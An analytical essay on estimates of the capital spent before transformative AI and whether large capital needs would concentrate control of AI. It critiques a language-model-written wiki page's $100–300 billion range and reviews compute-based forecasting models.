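# How much capital is spent before transformative AI, and what that means for who controls it

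## The argument that large capital needs put AI in few hands

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which no AI has done so far. The companies trying to build it spend heavily on chips, buildings and electricity, and some estimates put the total spent before AI transforms the economy at $100 billion to $300 billion. Many people conclude from figures like these that few organisations will control AI, because few have that much money. That argument has several steps, and any one of them can fail even if the others hold.

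### What counts as transformative

The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a category that turned on AI's effect on the world and left aside its resemblance to a human mind. His rough definition is the comparison with the two revolutions. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a longer one, which any of these would satisfy:

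- AI able to do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size
- AI able to do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human employees, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages
- a technology itself made of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition

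Karnofsky conceded that this definition is also far from precise. Under either definition, a system could qualify by outperforming people in a handful of important fields, without being conscious or broadly capable. Transformative AI therefore differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

Comparing transformative AI to the industrial revolution is also a stronger claim than it sounds. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has accustomed them to something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the first industrial revolution than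 around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares four definitions of transformative AI, finds all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposes three levels. AI is "narrowly transformative" if it could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. It is "transformative" if the change reaches most important parts of life, as electricity did, and "radically transformative" only if the change matches the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs to the third level, so someone who uses the term for a change like the one electricity brought means something smaller than he does.

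Economists have proposed different numerical thresholds for transformative AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal set theirs at the point where AI raises the growth of total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) to at least three to five times its historical average. Their earlier draft in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) lists other thresholds, including output growth of 30 percent a year and the ability to do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs. The draft notes that counting tasks is a problem because machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what workers did in 1800, and people moved on to other work. The three economists do not expect any indicator to show a single sharp boundary.

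Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model three paths to 2030 and describe the effects as transformative only in the extreme one, where AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and GDP grows by 15 percent a year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI most strictly, as machines that, unaided, do every economically valuable task better than humans.

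Any estimate of the money spent before transformative AI depends partly on how "transformative AI" is defined. AI that does half of today's cognitive work would presumably arrive sooner, and after less spending, than AI that beats people at everything.

### What the money buys

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, need capital mainly for compute, which means both the computing power used to develop and run models and the chips that supply it. The chips are accelerators, processors designed to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. They need fast memory beside them, networking to make thousands of them work as one machine, a data centre to house them, and electricity to run and cool them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) adds engineering labour and repeated experimentation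 to these capital needs.

A training run is the computation that produces one model. The developer's software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The usual measure of a run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP. For example, suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them 40 percent busy for 100 days. The run comes to about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Researchers also use compute before the run, on smaller experiments that help them decide what is worth training. The developer needs compute again each time someone uses the finished model, a stage known as inference. A popular model may therefore keep using chips and power long after training ends.

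Developers keep buying more computing power because doing so has improved their models. In a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), the economist Anton Korinek attributed this investment to scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's performance improves predictably as computing power grows. This predictability makes a larger training run look less risky to those funding it.

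*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth in compute for notable frontier training runs at around 4.5 times a year since 2010, though many of the recent data points are informal estimates with wide error bars. Over the same period, better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly threefold a year. Together, these rates give growth of more than ten times a year in "effective" training compute, meaning the raw computation a developer would have needed without the better algorithms. The growth of the largest runs tends to reduce the number of developers who can afford them, but better algorithms tend to let more developers afford to reproduce any given level of capability.

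Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Salaries, electricity bills and, typically, rent for another company's computers are running costs. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta, the largest owners of data centres, are known as hyperscalers and account for much of the relevant capex. A frontier developer that rents from one of them can train an expensive model while owning few of the chips, so the company that provides the capital may not be the one that uses it. A commitment is a promise to spend or invest later, and it may carry conditions.

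### What it would mean to control AI

Receiving the profits from AI is different from controlling it, though discussions of concentration often conflate the two. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* warns that the gains from faster growth will probably go to a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, but this is a warning about income. A shareholder could receive a great deal of that income without any say in how a lab builds its models.

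Control, for the purposes of the argument, means making four decisions:

- which models to train
- what safeguards to put on them
- who may use them, and for what
- when to stop, whether that means halting a training run, withholding a finished model or withdrawing one already in use

Some of these decisions look mundane. Marciniak points out that a provider's terms of service can determine what kinds of research a customer may do with a model, how long the provider keeps the customer's data and when it may suspend an account. He calls this "private governance", meaning decisions that are legally private but work much like public rules for the people who depend on the service. In his account, the danger to rights is greatest where the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and no effective review exists; he does not list size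 alone as a condition.

Different parties can also hold formal and effective control over the same decision. Formal control is the legal right to decide, and effective control is the practical ability to determine the outcome. A company's board might have the right to continue a training run while a supplier could end it by cutting off the chips. Anyone arguing about who controls AI has to specify which kind of control they mean, because money may buy one kind without the other.

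### The four premises

Written out in full, the inference from capital to control runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI needs a very large amount of capital, hundreds of billions of dollars or more.
2. Only a few organisations can assemble that much.
3. The organisations that supply or spend the capital make the decisions about how AI is developed and used.
4. No outside authority, above all no state, overrides those decisions.

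Therefore a few organisations, the ones with the capital, will control transformative AI.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If the cost turns out to be modest, a university or a mid-sized company could build such a system, and wealth would confer no special advantage. If the cost is large but hundreds of firms, funds and governments can each raise the money, it excludes almost no important actor. If the money comes from a few sources but founders or independent directors make the decisions, the funders have an investment but little control. Scholars of law and economics have long disputed how far a company's owners really direct it. Finally, if a government can forbid a training run or order a company to release a model, it has final control however few companies there are. Control might then rest in even fewer hands, but it would belong to the state, whose authority would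 not come from having paid for the chips.

The whole argument is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. If each of the four premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. The premises are not independent, since a higher cost under the first makes the second more likely, so this figure only illustrates how quickly the uncertainty adds up.

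If one of the argument's premises is false, control of AI could still end up in few hands, because concentration has other possible causes. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarises work by Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton that traces concentration to network effects and data advantages as well as to high fixed costs. Even a cheap technology could end up with one dominant supplier if it has strong network effects.

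### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Competition scholars have developed the first half of the argument most carefully. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine the risk that the AI market "tips" towards a dominant firm, and the consequences of vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of their study, says that computing costs and data requirements may make the market for the most advanced models extremely concentrated. Developers also have growing reasons to combine with chip makers and sellers of consumer products. Korinek and Vipra also discuss how such concentration could become an unprecedented accumulation of power. But they evaluate policy remedies too, which makes little sense unless governments can still act, so they treat the fourth premise as something policy can change.

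Marciniak describes a mechanism that would keep the leading firms ahead. High fixed costs favour firms that can fund large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. More compute produces better models, which attract customers, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. He too stops short of the full conclusion that capital needs put AI in few hands, because European data protection, competition and AI law all constrain what these companies do.

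Writers on the concentration of power start with what control of AI would be worth, rather than how much capital it takes to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists, among the dangers of very rapid AI progress, a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). It names politicians as well as the chief executives of AI companies as the people likely to hold most power over its development. The inclusion of politicians fits poorly with the fourth premise. The paper's proposed defences include spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

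*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) makes the most extreme version of the argument. It starts from the claim that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price towards zero and the people who produce it struggle to earn a return. Actors with enough capital to gather and exploit information at scale can still profit from it, and AI makes exploiting it easier. Each merger between such actors adds to their advantage. The paper calls the limit of this process a "capital singularity", in which very few actors, or only one, hold financial, informational and market power. It also defends something close to the fourth premise, arguing that regulation from above will fall short because AI companies have political influence, rules adapt slowly and sovereign states struggle to coordinate.

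The doubts mostly concern the second premise. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal's research agenda, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, contrasts the success of ever-larger models with that of open-source models and cheap models that perform nearly as well, which could support competition. It leaves open whether one AI system, a few comparable ones or many will dominate. The wiki entry *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence* finds reasons for doubt in the evidence from Korinek and Vipra's own paper, which includes fierce price competition and the quick rise of a new entrant.

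According to a summary by Agrawal and colleagues, Aaron Chatterji, Daniel Rock and Eduard Talamás argue that large corporations lose traditional advantages, such as attracting the best talent, once any start-up can use genius-level AI. This is a serious argument about firms that use AI, but it applies much less to firms that build it, because the start-up still depends on a supplier that sets the terms of access.

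Vincent and colleagues argue that open models, which developers publish for others to run, may not spread power as hoped if the best closed models keep or widen their lead, or if making money from an open model itself takes a great deal of capital.

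## What the range of $100 billion to $300 billion measures

The range comes from *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment*, a February 2026 wiki page on how AI laboratories might spend money before transformative AI. To use the range as support for the first premise, that transformative AI needs a very large amount of capital, we need to know whose spending it covers and over what period. The page gives conflicting answers, and its tables don't fit any of them well.

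### Who publishes the page

The page belongs to the Longterm Wiki, a site about AI and the long-run future. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, started it as an experiment. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that large language models write all of it, mostly through Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. Adding a basic page costs him about $3 to $6, and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30. He warned that a percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess. In a reply about a different page, he recommended being "a bit paranoid when it comes to specifics", though he thinks the wiki is normally decent.

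His warning applies to the page on capital. The source listed for its main investment table is "author estimates", and the author is a language model. Anthropic, which made the model, is also one of the laboratories whose spending the page estimates.

Some of the page's specifics are wrong. It puts the electricity use of American data centres at about 40 terawatt-hours a year and projects 945 by 2030, an increase of more than twentyfold. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for the whole world in 2024, which the agency expects to more than double by 2030. The model therefore probably applied a worldwide projection of 945 to the United States.

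The wiki also checks its citations automatically. One check of Longterm Wiki's *Pre-TAI Capital Deployment* marked a footnote "contradicted" because the source cited for OpenAI's projected $9 billion loss in 2025 does not mention that loss. Another language model ran the check and reported 50 percent confidence.

### One range with several units

The page opens with the question of how frontier laboratories could "collectively" spend $100 billion to $300 billion or more before transformative AI. Its closing summary instead gives that range as the spending of each major laboratory over the next 5 to 10 years, and puts the industry's total at $1 trillion to $3 trillion. Its list of uncertainties mentions training runs of $100 billion or more, so the bottom of the range also appears as the cost of a single model. *Planning for Frontier Lab Scaling*, a companion page, applies the range to each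 laboratory, as the closing summary does.

If there were five laboratories and the range measured their combined spending, they would spend an average of $20 billion to $60 billion each. If it measured the spending of each laboratory, the total for all five would be $500 billion to $1.5 trillion.

The page's projections for 2025 to 2030 do not settle whether the range covers all the laboratories together or each one separately. They give OpenAI and Google DeepMind $100 billion to $200 billion each, Meta's AI division $80 billion to $150 billion, Anthropic $50 billion to $100 billion, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, $20 billion to $50 billion. The total of $350 billion to $700 billion is too high for a combined range. The individual projections are rather low for a range that covers each laboratory, since none reaches $300 billion and xAI's does not reach $100 billion. Every upper figure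 has a plus sign after it, though, so none is a ceiling.

The page never derives the two ends of the range. It takes $100 billion and $300 billion as possible budgets and divides them by category:

| Category | Share | Amount if the budget is $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Compute infrastructure | 50–65% | $150–195 billion |
| Compute for training models | 10–20% | $30–60 billion |
| Talent | 10–15% | $30–45 billion |
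| Other research and development | 5–10% | $15–30 billion |
| Acquisitions | 2–8% | $6–24 billion |
| Operations | 3–5% | $9–15 billion |
| Safety and alignment | 1–5% | $3–15 billion |

The page explains that infrastructure gets much more than training because a training run lasts only months, while customers use the finished models continuously. That is reasonable, but the two rows may overlap. Chips make up 40 to 50 percent of a data centre's cost in the page's breakdown, and a laboratory that owns its chips also trains on them. The table counts those chips twice if the training row includes their cost, but not if that row covers only computing rented from other companies. The page doesn't specify which it covers.

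The safety share is even less certain. The page estimates current safety spending at $700 million to $1.25 billion a year, or roughly 1 to 5 percent of laboratories' spending. It also says capabilities spending is 50 to 200 times safety spending, which implies a safety share of about 0.5 to 2 percent. *Safety Spending at Scale*, from the same wiki, gives a narrower range of 100 to 150 times, or a share of at most 1 percent. The estimates may differ partly because they use different spending totals. A billion dollars of safety research is 5 percent of a $20 billion laboratory budget but 0.25 percent of $400 billion in capital expenditure.

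### Totals that grow with the wait

For the industry as a whole, the page gives three totals, depending on when transformative AI arrives:

- $500 billion to $1 trillion if it arrives by 2027 or 2028
- $1 trillion to $3 trillion if it arrives between 2030 and 2032
- $3 trillion to $10 trillion or more if it arrives in 2035 or later

The three scenarios differ mostly in how many years of spending they cover, rather than in how much they estimate transformative AI costs. Projections elsewhere on the page put total AI investment at $340 billion to $630 billion a year for 2026 to 2028. Multiplying that rate by two, five and ten years gives about $0.7–1.3 trillion, $1.7–3.2 trillion and $3.4–6.3 trillion, which is close to the three scenarios' totals. A later arrival therefore comes with a larger total even if the extra years of spending contributed nothing.

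The same projections total $1.7 trillion to $3 trillion for 2024 to 2028, about three times the figure for an arrival by 2027 or 2028. The two figures could be compatible if the scenario's total begins after 2024, but the scenario has no start date. The 2025 column also has an error. Its rows add up to $400 billion to $430 billion, but the printed total is about $470 billion.

The page's own table contradicts its claim that a year of AI spending exceeds the cost of every earlier government megaproject combined. In 2024 dollars, the table lists $30 billion for the Manhattan Project, $200 billion for Apollo, $600 billion for the US interstate highways, $5 billion for the Human Genome Project and at least $35 billion for ITER, the experimental fusion reactor. These total about $870 billion, compared with $470 billion for AI in 2025, even with the addition error. The claim holds if it covers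 only the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the Human Genome Project, the three that the page names just before making it.

Comparing annual spending would have been fairer, and would have shown AI to be larger. The highway figure covers 35 years, and the page gives peak highway spending as $25 billion a year. Peak annual spending on all five projects adds up to about $66 billion, far less than was spent on AI in 2025.

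### What a spending figure has to specify

Discussions of AI spending often mix incompatible measures. Marciniak warns that venture capital, corporate capital expenditure, public research funding and total fixed-capital formation (an economy's whole investment in lasting assets) are different statistical categories, and that comparing them can make AI investment look more exceptional than it is. He cites a Stanford count of $33.9 billion in private investment in generative AI in 2024, while the wiki page's total for "AI-related capital" that year is about $290 billion. Both could be right, because the larger figure includes big technology companies' data centres and government programmes.

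A spending figure may refer to one training run, one laboratory or the whole industry. The wiki page estimates that a model in the class of OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, costs $500 million to $2 billion to train. For models after 2028, it gives a speculative estimate of $10 billion to $50 billion or more. Even that would be a small part of the $1 trillion or more it projects for the industry, so a high industry total does not mean that others cannot afford to train a single model.

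The period a total covers matters as much. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from their quarterly results. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months of the year and have spent over $2 trillion since they were founded. A running total includes equipment that has since worn out. About 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. Many of the servers in a ten-year total would therefore be out of service by the end of the period.

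Commitments can be far larger than spending. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter and ended it with $924 billion in future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together these are about 21 times the quarter's spending and will fall due over many years. The wiki page blurs this distinction by listing $500 billion for Stargate, a data-centre programme built around OpenAI, in a column for money that laboratories have raised or have available. It then gives the programme a "peak annual spend" of $125 billion, which is the $500 billion divided evenly over four years. Near-term plans can slip too. Microsoft cut its expected 2026 spending by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

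Capital expenditure also covers more than AI. According to the wiki page, AI accounted for an estimated 50 to 80 percent of the $355 billion to $400 billion that five large companies planned to spend in 2025, or about $180 billion to $320 billion. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51.1 billion went to AWS, its cloud business, which also hosts a lot of ordinary computing. But a company's capital expenditure can also leave out data centres that it will use. Meta has committed to pay 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, where it will later lease the buildings, and others will provide the remaining $33 billion or so.

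Sources differ somewhat even on what the companies have already spent. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, gives $207 billion for the same four companies in the same quarter. For the first nine months of 2026, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, gives $496.7 billion, about $18 billion less than Fitzgerald. One reason is that Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which work much like buying equipment in instalments. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, puts Amazon's quarter at $75.9 billion, almost $3 billion below Fitzgerald's figure. Murugaboopathy's nine-month total is $556.9 billion because it includes a fifth company, Oracle. When the same companies are counted, the gaps are only a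 few percent, which is too small to affect any argument about control.

The most important distinction for the first premise is between money spent and money needed. Companies spend what they can finance and expect to earn back, and much of that goes to serving customers or matching a rival's capacity. Meta told investors that its AI model, Muse, takes a great deal of computing to run, and that the company expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it succeeds, this year's spending on Muse will be a poor guide to what such a system needs.

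During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, companies evidently invested far more than the internet needed to grow. According to Marciniak, the capital expenditure of listed American telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, while demand for digital communication kept growing. The spending in 2000 reflected what competing carriers hoped to earn.

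Past spending could also be less than transformative AI requires. The total alone is not enough to determine whether it is more or less than required, which would take a model of how much computing transformative AI would need.

### The same dollars counted three ways

Adding two correct figures together can be a mistake. Suppose a cloud company invests $6 billion in a laboratory and a chip maker invests $4 billion. The laboratory spends the $10 billion on renting servers from the cloud company. To supply those servers, the cloud company builds a data centre for $10 billion, paying $6 billion to the same chip maker for chips and $4 billion to outside contractors for the building and power equipment.

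How much was spent on AI? It depends on what one adds up:

| Method | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Add every announcement | $10 billion of investment, $10 billion of rent, $10 billion of construction and chips | $30 billion |
| Add funding and capital expenditure | $10 billion of investment, $10 billion of construction and chips | $20 billion |
| Count capital expenditure only | $10 billion of construction and chips | $10 billion |

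Investors put $10 billion into the laboratory, the laboratory paid $10 billion for computing, and the data centre cost $10 billion. Each figure is accurate, but adding them together gives $30 billion, which is three times the cost of the only data centre built.

Even the lowest count is more than the three companies together paid to outsiders. The chip maker invested $4 billion in the laboratory and then received $6 billion for its chips, so part of the money returned to it. The only cash that left the group was the $4 billion for the contractors and whatever the chip maker paid to have its chips made.

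The wiki page uses the second method. For 2025, it adds $250 billion to $280 billion of AI-related capital expenditure by large technology companies to at least $100 billion of funding for AI laboratories, for a total of $350 billion or more. Amazon is counted in both figures, as a company building data centres and as an $8 billion investor in Anthropic. If the laboratories had spent all their funding renting servers that the technology companies bought that year, the total without double counting would be the capital expenditure alone. The real overlap is smaller, since laboratories also pay salaries and rent servers bought in earlier years, but the page doesn't estimate it.

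Measures of the telecommunications boom had a similar problem because carriers swapped and leased capacity on one another's networks. Marciniak cites research by Hogendorn, who separated those deals from the cable routes each carrier physically owned. The overbuilding then looked less extensive than the headline measures had suggested.

### What the range can still describe

As a total for the whole industry, the range is out of date, though the plus sign after the $300 billion keeps it from being false. Four companies' combined capital expenditure fell within the range in the third quarter of 2026 and exceeded it over the first nine months of the year. If only 50 percent of large technology companies' capital expenditure went to AI, the lowest share the wiki page considers, they spent more than $420 billion on AI in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, and transformative AI has not arrived.

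The range is not a much better fit for companies that build their own data centres. Alphabet expects capital expenditure of $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026), so one year of its spending falls in the middle of a range meant to cover 5 to 10 years. That money also pays for Google's search engine and its cloud customers, and Google DeepMind's share of it is not public. The estimate for xAI is the most outdated. The page's estimate was $20 billion to $50 billion or more between 2025 and 2030, but SpaceX, now xAI's parent, plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centres in 2027 alone, according to Finance.ua.

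The range still applies to a laboratory that rents most of its computing. Spread over 5 to 10 years, $100 billion to $300 billion is $10 billion to $60 billion a year. According to the wiki page, OpenAI has annualised revenue of $20 billion and loses about $9 billion a year, which suggests its spending is already within those limits. On this reading, the range is what one competitor might spend, mostly on cloud companies, over several years of trying to build transformative AI. We can't infer from it whether that would be enough to succeed, or whether someone else could do it for less.

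## How much capital transformative AI may need

An estimate of the capital transformative AI needs has to start with computing, which takes most of the money. The computing cost depends on the number of operations needed to train such a system and the price per operation. The price is fairly well known, but the number of operations is uncertain by a factor of at least a thousand.

### The price of one training run

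The basic formula is a single division:

cost of a run = FLOP required ÷ FLOP bought per dollar

Suppose a chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, a developer uses 40 percent of that capacity, and the chip rents for $2 an hour. In an hour the chip performs 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, so a dollar buys about 7.2 × 10<sup>17</sup>. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP then costs about $1.4 billion, and one of 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP costs about $139 billion.

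These inputs are illustrative, but buying the chips gives a similar answer. *GATE* (2025), a paper from the research institute Epoch AI, prices Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of about this speed, at around $40,000 and assumes that roughly 30 percent of chips wear out each year. At 40 percent use, such a chip performs about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per dollar over its life, excluding the cost of networking, buildings and electricity.

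The price of a given run falls as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips have historically provided about 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, the $139 billion run would cost about $37 billion after five years.

Better algorithms could cut it much further, though forecasters disagree about how quickly they reduce the FLOP required. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years. An earlier measurement had found a halving every 16 months, but it came from image recognition, where researchers were competing directly to cut computing costs. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy has it halving roughly every year. Two studies that *GATE* cites, on computer vision (2022) and language models (2024), find a reduction of about 2.5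 times a year, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* used threefold. Applied for five years to the same run, on top of cheaper chips, these rates give very different costs:

| FLOP needed for the same performance | Reduction over five years | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | $37 billion |
| Halves every two and a half years | 4 times | $9 billion |
| Halves every year | 32 times | $1.2 billion |
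| Falls about 2.5 times a year | 100 times | $370 million |
| Falls threefold a year | 243 times | $150 million |

A developer who waited five years might therefore pay anywhere from a fifteenth to a nine-hundredth of today's price. I would put little weight on the bottom rows, though. Researchers measure these rates by how much cheaper it has become to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached. No model has reached transformative performance, so nobody can check whether its cost is falling as fast. *GATE* also acknowledges that a single number for algorithmic progress hides differences between small and large runs. It suggests that efficiency could peak at anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times its 2025 level. At threefold annual progress, the lower limit would be reached in under four years.

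### How much computing, and who would pay for it

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate the FLOP required. Her main reference point was the human brain, and her calculation had five steps:

1. She took the brain to do the equivalent of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second, and guessed that an AI model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as much to match it.
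2. From that rate she estimated how large the model would be and how many examples it would have to learn from. The answer depends heavily on how long the model must work at a task before it learns whether it succeeded, which could be a second or several years.
3. She reduced the requirement over time to allow for better algorithms, and lowered the price of computing to allow for better chips.
4. She assumed how much the most willing developer would spend on a single run in each year.
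5. The chance that someone could train a transformative model by a given year was then the chance that the FLOP required were fewer than the FLOP that money would buy.

Cotra also based estimates on how much computation it takes for a person to grow up and for animals to evolve. If an AI system learned as efficiently as a person does, it would need only the computation a person's brain does while growing up, around 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which costs $1.4 million at the illustrative price. If developers had to repeat all of animal evolution, they would need about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, which would cost more than a billion times the world's yearly output. She gave the evolutionary estimate a weight of 10 percent. She gave the childhood estimate 5 percent, partly because developers had already trained models with nearly that much computation and none had been transformative.

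She gave another 10 percent to the possibility that none of her approaches would work. In that case the formula has no answer, because no amount of FLOP would be enough with the methods she considered. The first premise would also fail, because capital could not buy transformative AI without a new idea.

Cotra's model takes spending as an input. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this would double about every two years, reaching the low hundreds of billions by 2040. She capped it at 1 percent of the GDP of the largest national economy. She based the cap on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which suggested that a government could spend about 0.75 percent of GDP a year for around four years. Because transformative AI would be worth more, she raised this to 1 percent a year for five years, or 5 percent of one year's GDP in total. She then assumed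 that a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, so the run itself could cost up to 1 percent of GDP.

For the United States today, that ceiling is about $300 billion for the run and $1.5 trillion for the project. The top of the wiki page's range would therefore pay for one run at Cotra's limit and nothing else. Her median date for an affordable run was 2052, though in 2022 she moved her forecast for transformative AI up to 2040. These dates also depend on her assumption about willingness to spend, so her model estimates what developers could train with hundreds of billions of dollars but is not independent evidence that they will need that much.

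In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 models that were each among the ten most computationally demanding at release. They estimated the chip time each run used, then added up the value the hardware lost during training and the cost of electricity. By this measure, the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost an estimated $40 million. At the same growth rate, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. If the trend continued beyond the period they projected, the cost would pass $100 billion in 2032.

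This method also assumes future spending, in this case by extending a past trend. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* does the same for investment, data and electricity, and treats continued recent growth as the baseline forecast. Neither method refers to a point at which AI becomes transformative, so a $100 billion training run in 2032 might be far more than a transformative system needs, or far too little.

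### Models that calculate the spending

Davidson built on Cotra's work but let AI affect the budget. His measure, effective compute, multiplies three things:

effective compute in the largest run = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Their growth rates add up. For example, if algorithms and chips together improve threefold in a year and spending doubles, effective compute grows sixfold.

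Davidson's median requirement is 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. At the illustrative price, that many operations would cost over 12,000 times the world's yearly output, so no budget could meet the requirement without technical progress. Suppose that nobody ever spends more than $100 billion on a run and that chips improve 30 percent a year from now. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, counting from 2020, the run becomes affordable in about 2036. If they only halve the requirement every two and a half years, it becomes affordable in the 2050s.

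Other estimates of the requirement are lower. A participant in the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* centred their estimate on 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. One standard deviation below the centre is 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, the size of the $139 billion run. A cost of hundreds of billions of dollars is therefore quite possible, but the cost could also be far lower or far higher.

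Davidson assumes a rate at which people increase investment in chips, research and training runs, including a surge once AI can automate about 6 percent of cognitive tasks. His simulation then calculates how automation speeds up research and enlarges the economy, which provides more money for the next training run. This process, together with a higher maximum budget than Cotra's, moves the median date for AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks from 2053 in her framework to 2043, when both use the same distribution of training requirements.

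The timing of the surge in investment depends on a detail of the simulation's code. When the FLOP needed to automate all tasks is raised and the FLOP needed for 20 percent is held fixed, the code lowers the FLOP needed for the first few percent. Raising the requirement for full automation a thousandfold in this way brings the surge forward by about two and a half years. That may happen in some scenarios, but I see no reason to expect it in general.

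*GATE* goes furthest in calculating spending rather than assuming it. It models a planner who runs the world economy for a typical household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and algorithms, and divides the hardware between training AI and running it. More training makes more tasks automatable, running AI supplies digital workers for those tasks, and their output can pay for more hardware. The planner makes these choices to give the household the most valuable consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

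With the standard settings, the planner immediately invests trillions of dollars in AI. Epoch AI's announcement of the model, *GATE* (2025), puts the spending at about 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give the optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion, 125 times the simulation's starting point of $200 billion.

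The reason is that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth roughly that much annually. Leaving aside interest, spending $25 trillion to bring full automation forward by one year could therefore be a bargain. The planner also earns returns well before full automation, since economic growth in the simulation can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks.

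Several assumptions drive this result:

- Enough computing can automate every task, including physical ones, without the cost of robots.
- Training a system that can do so takes 10<sup>36.5</sup> effective FLOP, a figure taken from Cotra.
- The planner knows in advance that the investment will succeed, and the whole economy shares the benefits.
- Building hardware too fast is wasteful, with costs that rise steeply as the pace increases.

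The last of these restrains spending, and the figure from Cotra may be too high. She estimated requirements for 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts effective FLOP from a 2025 baseline. If the paper used her estimate unchanged, it left out five years of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100 at the rate it cites.

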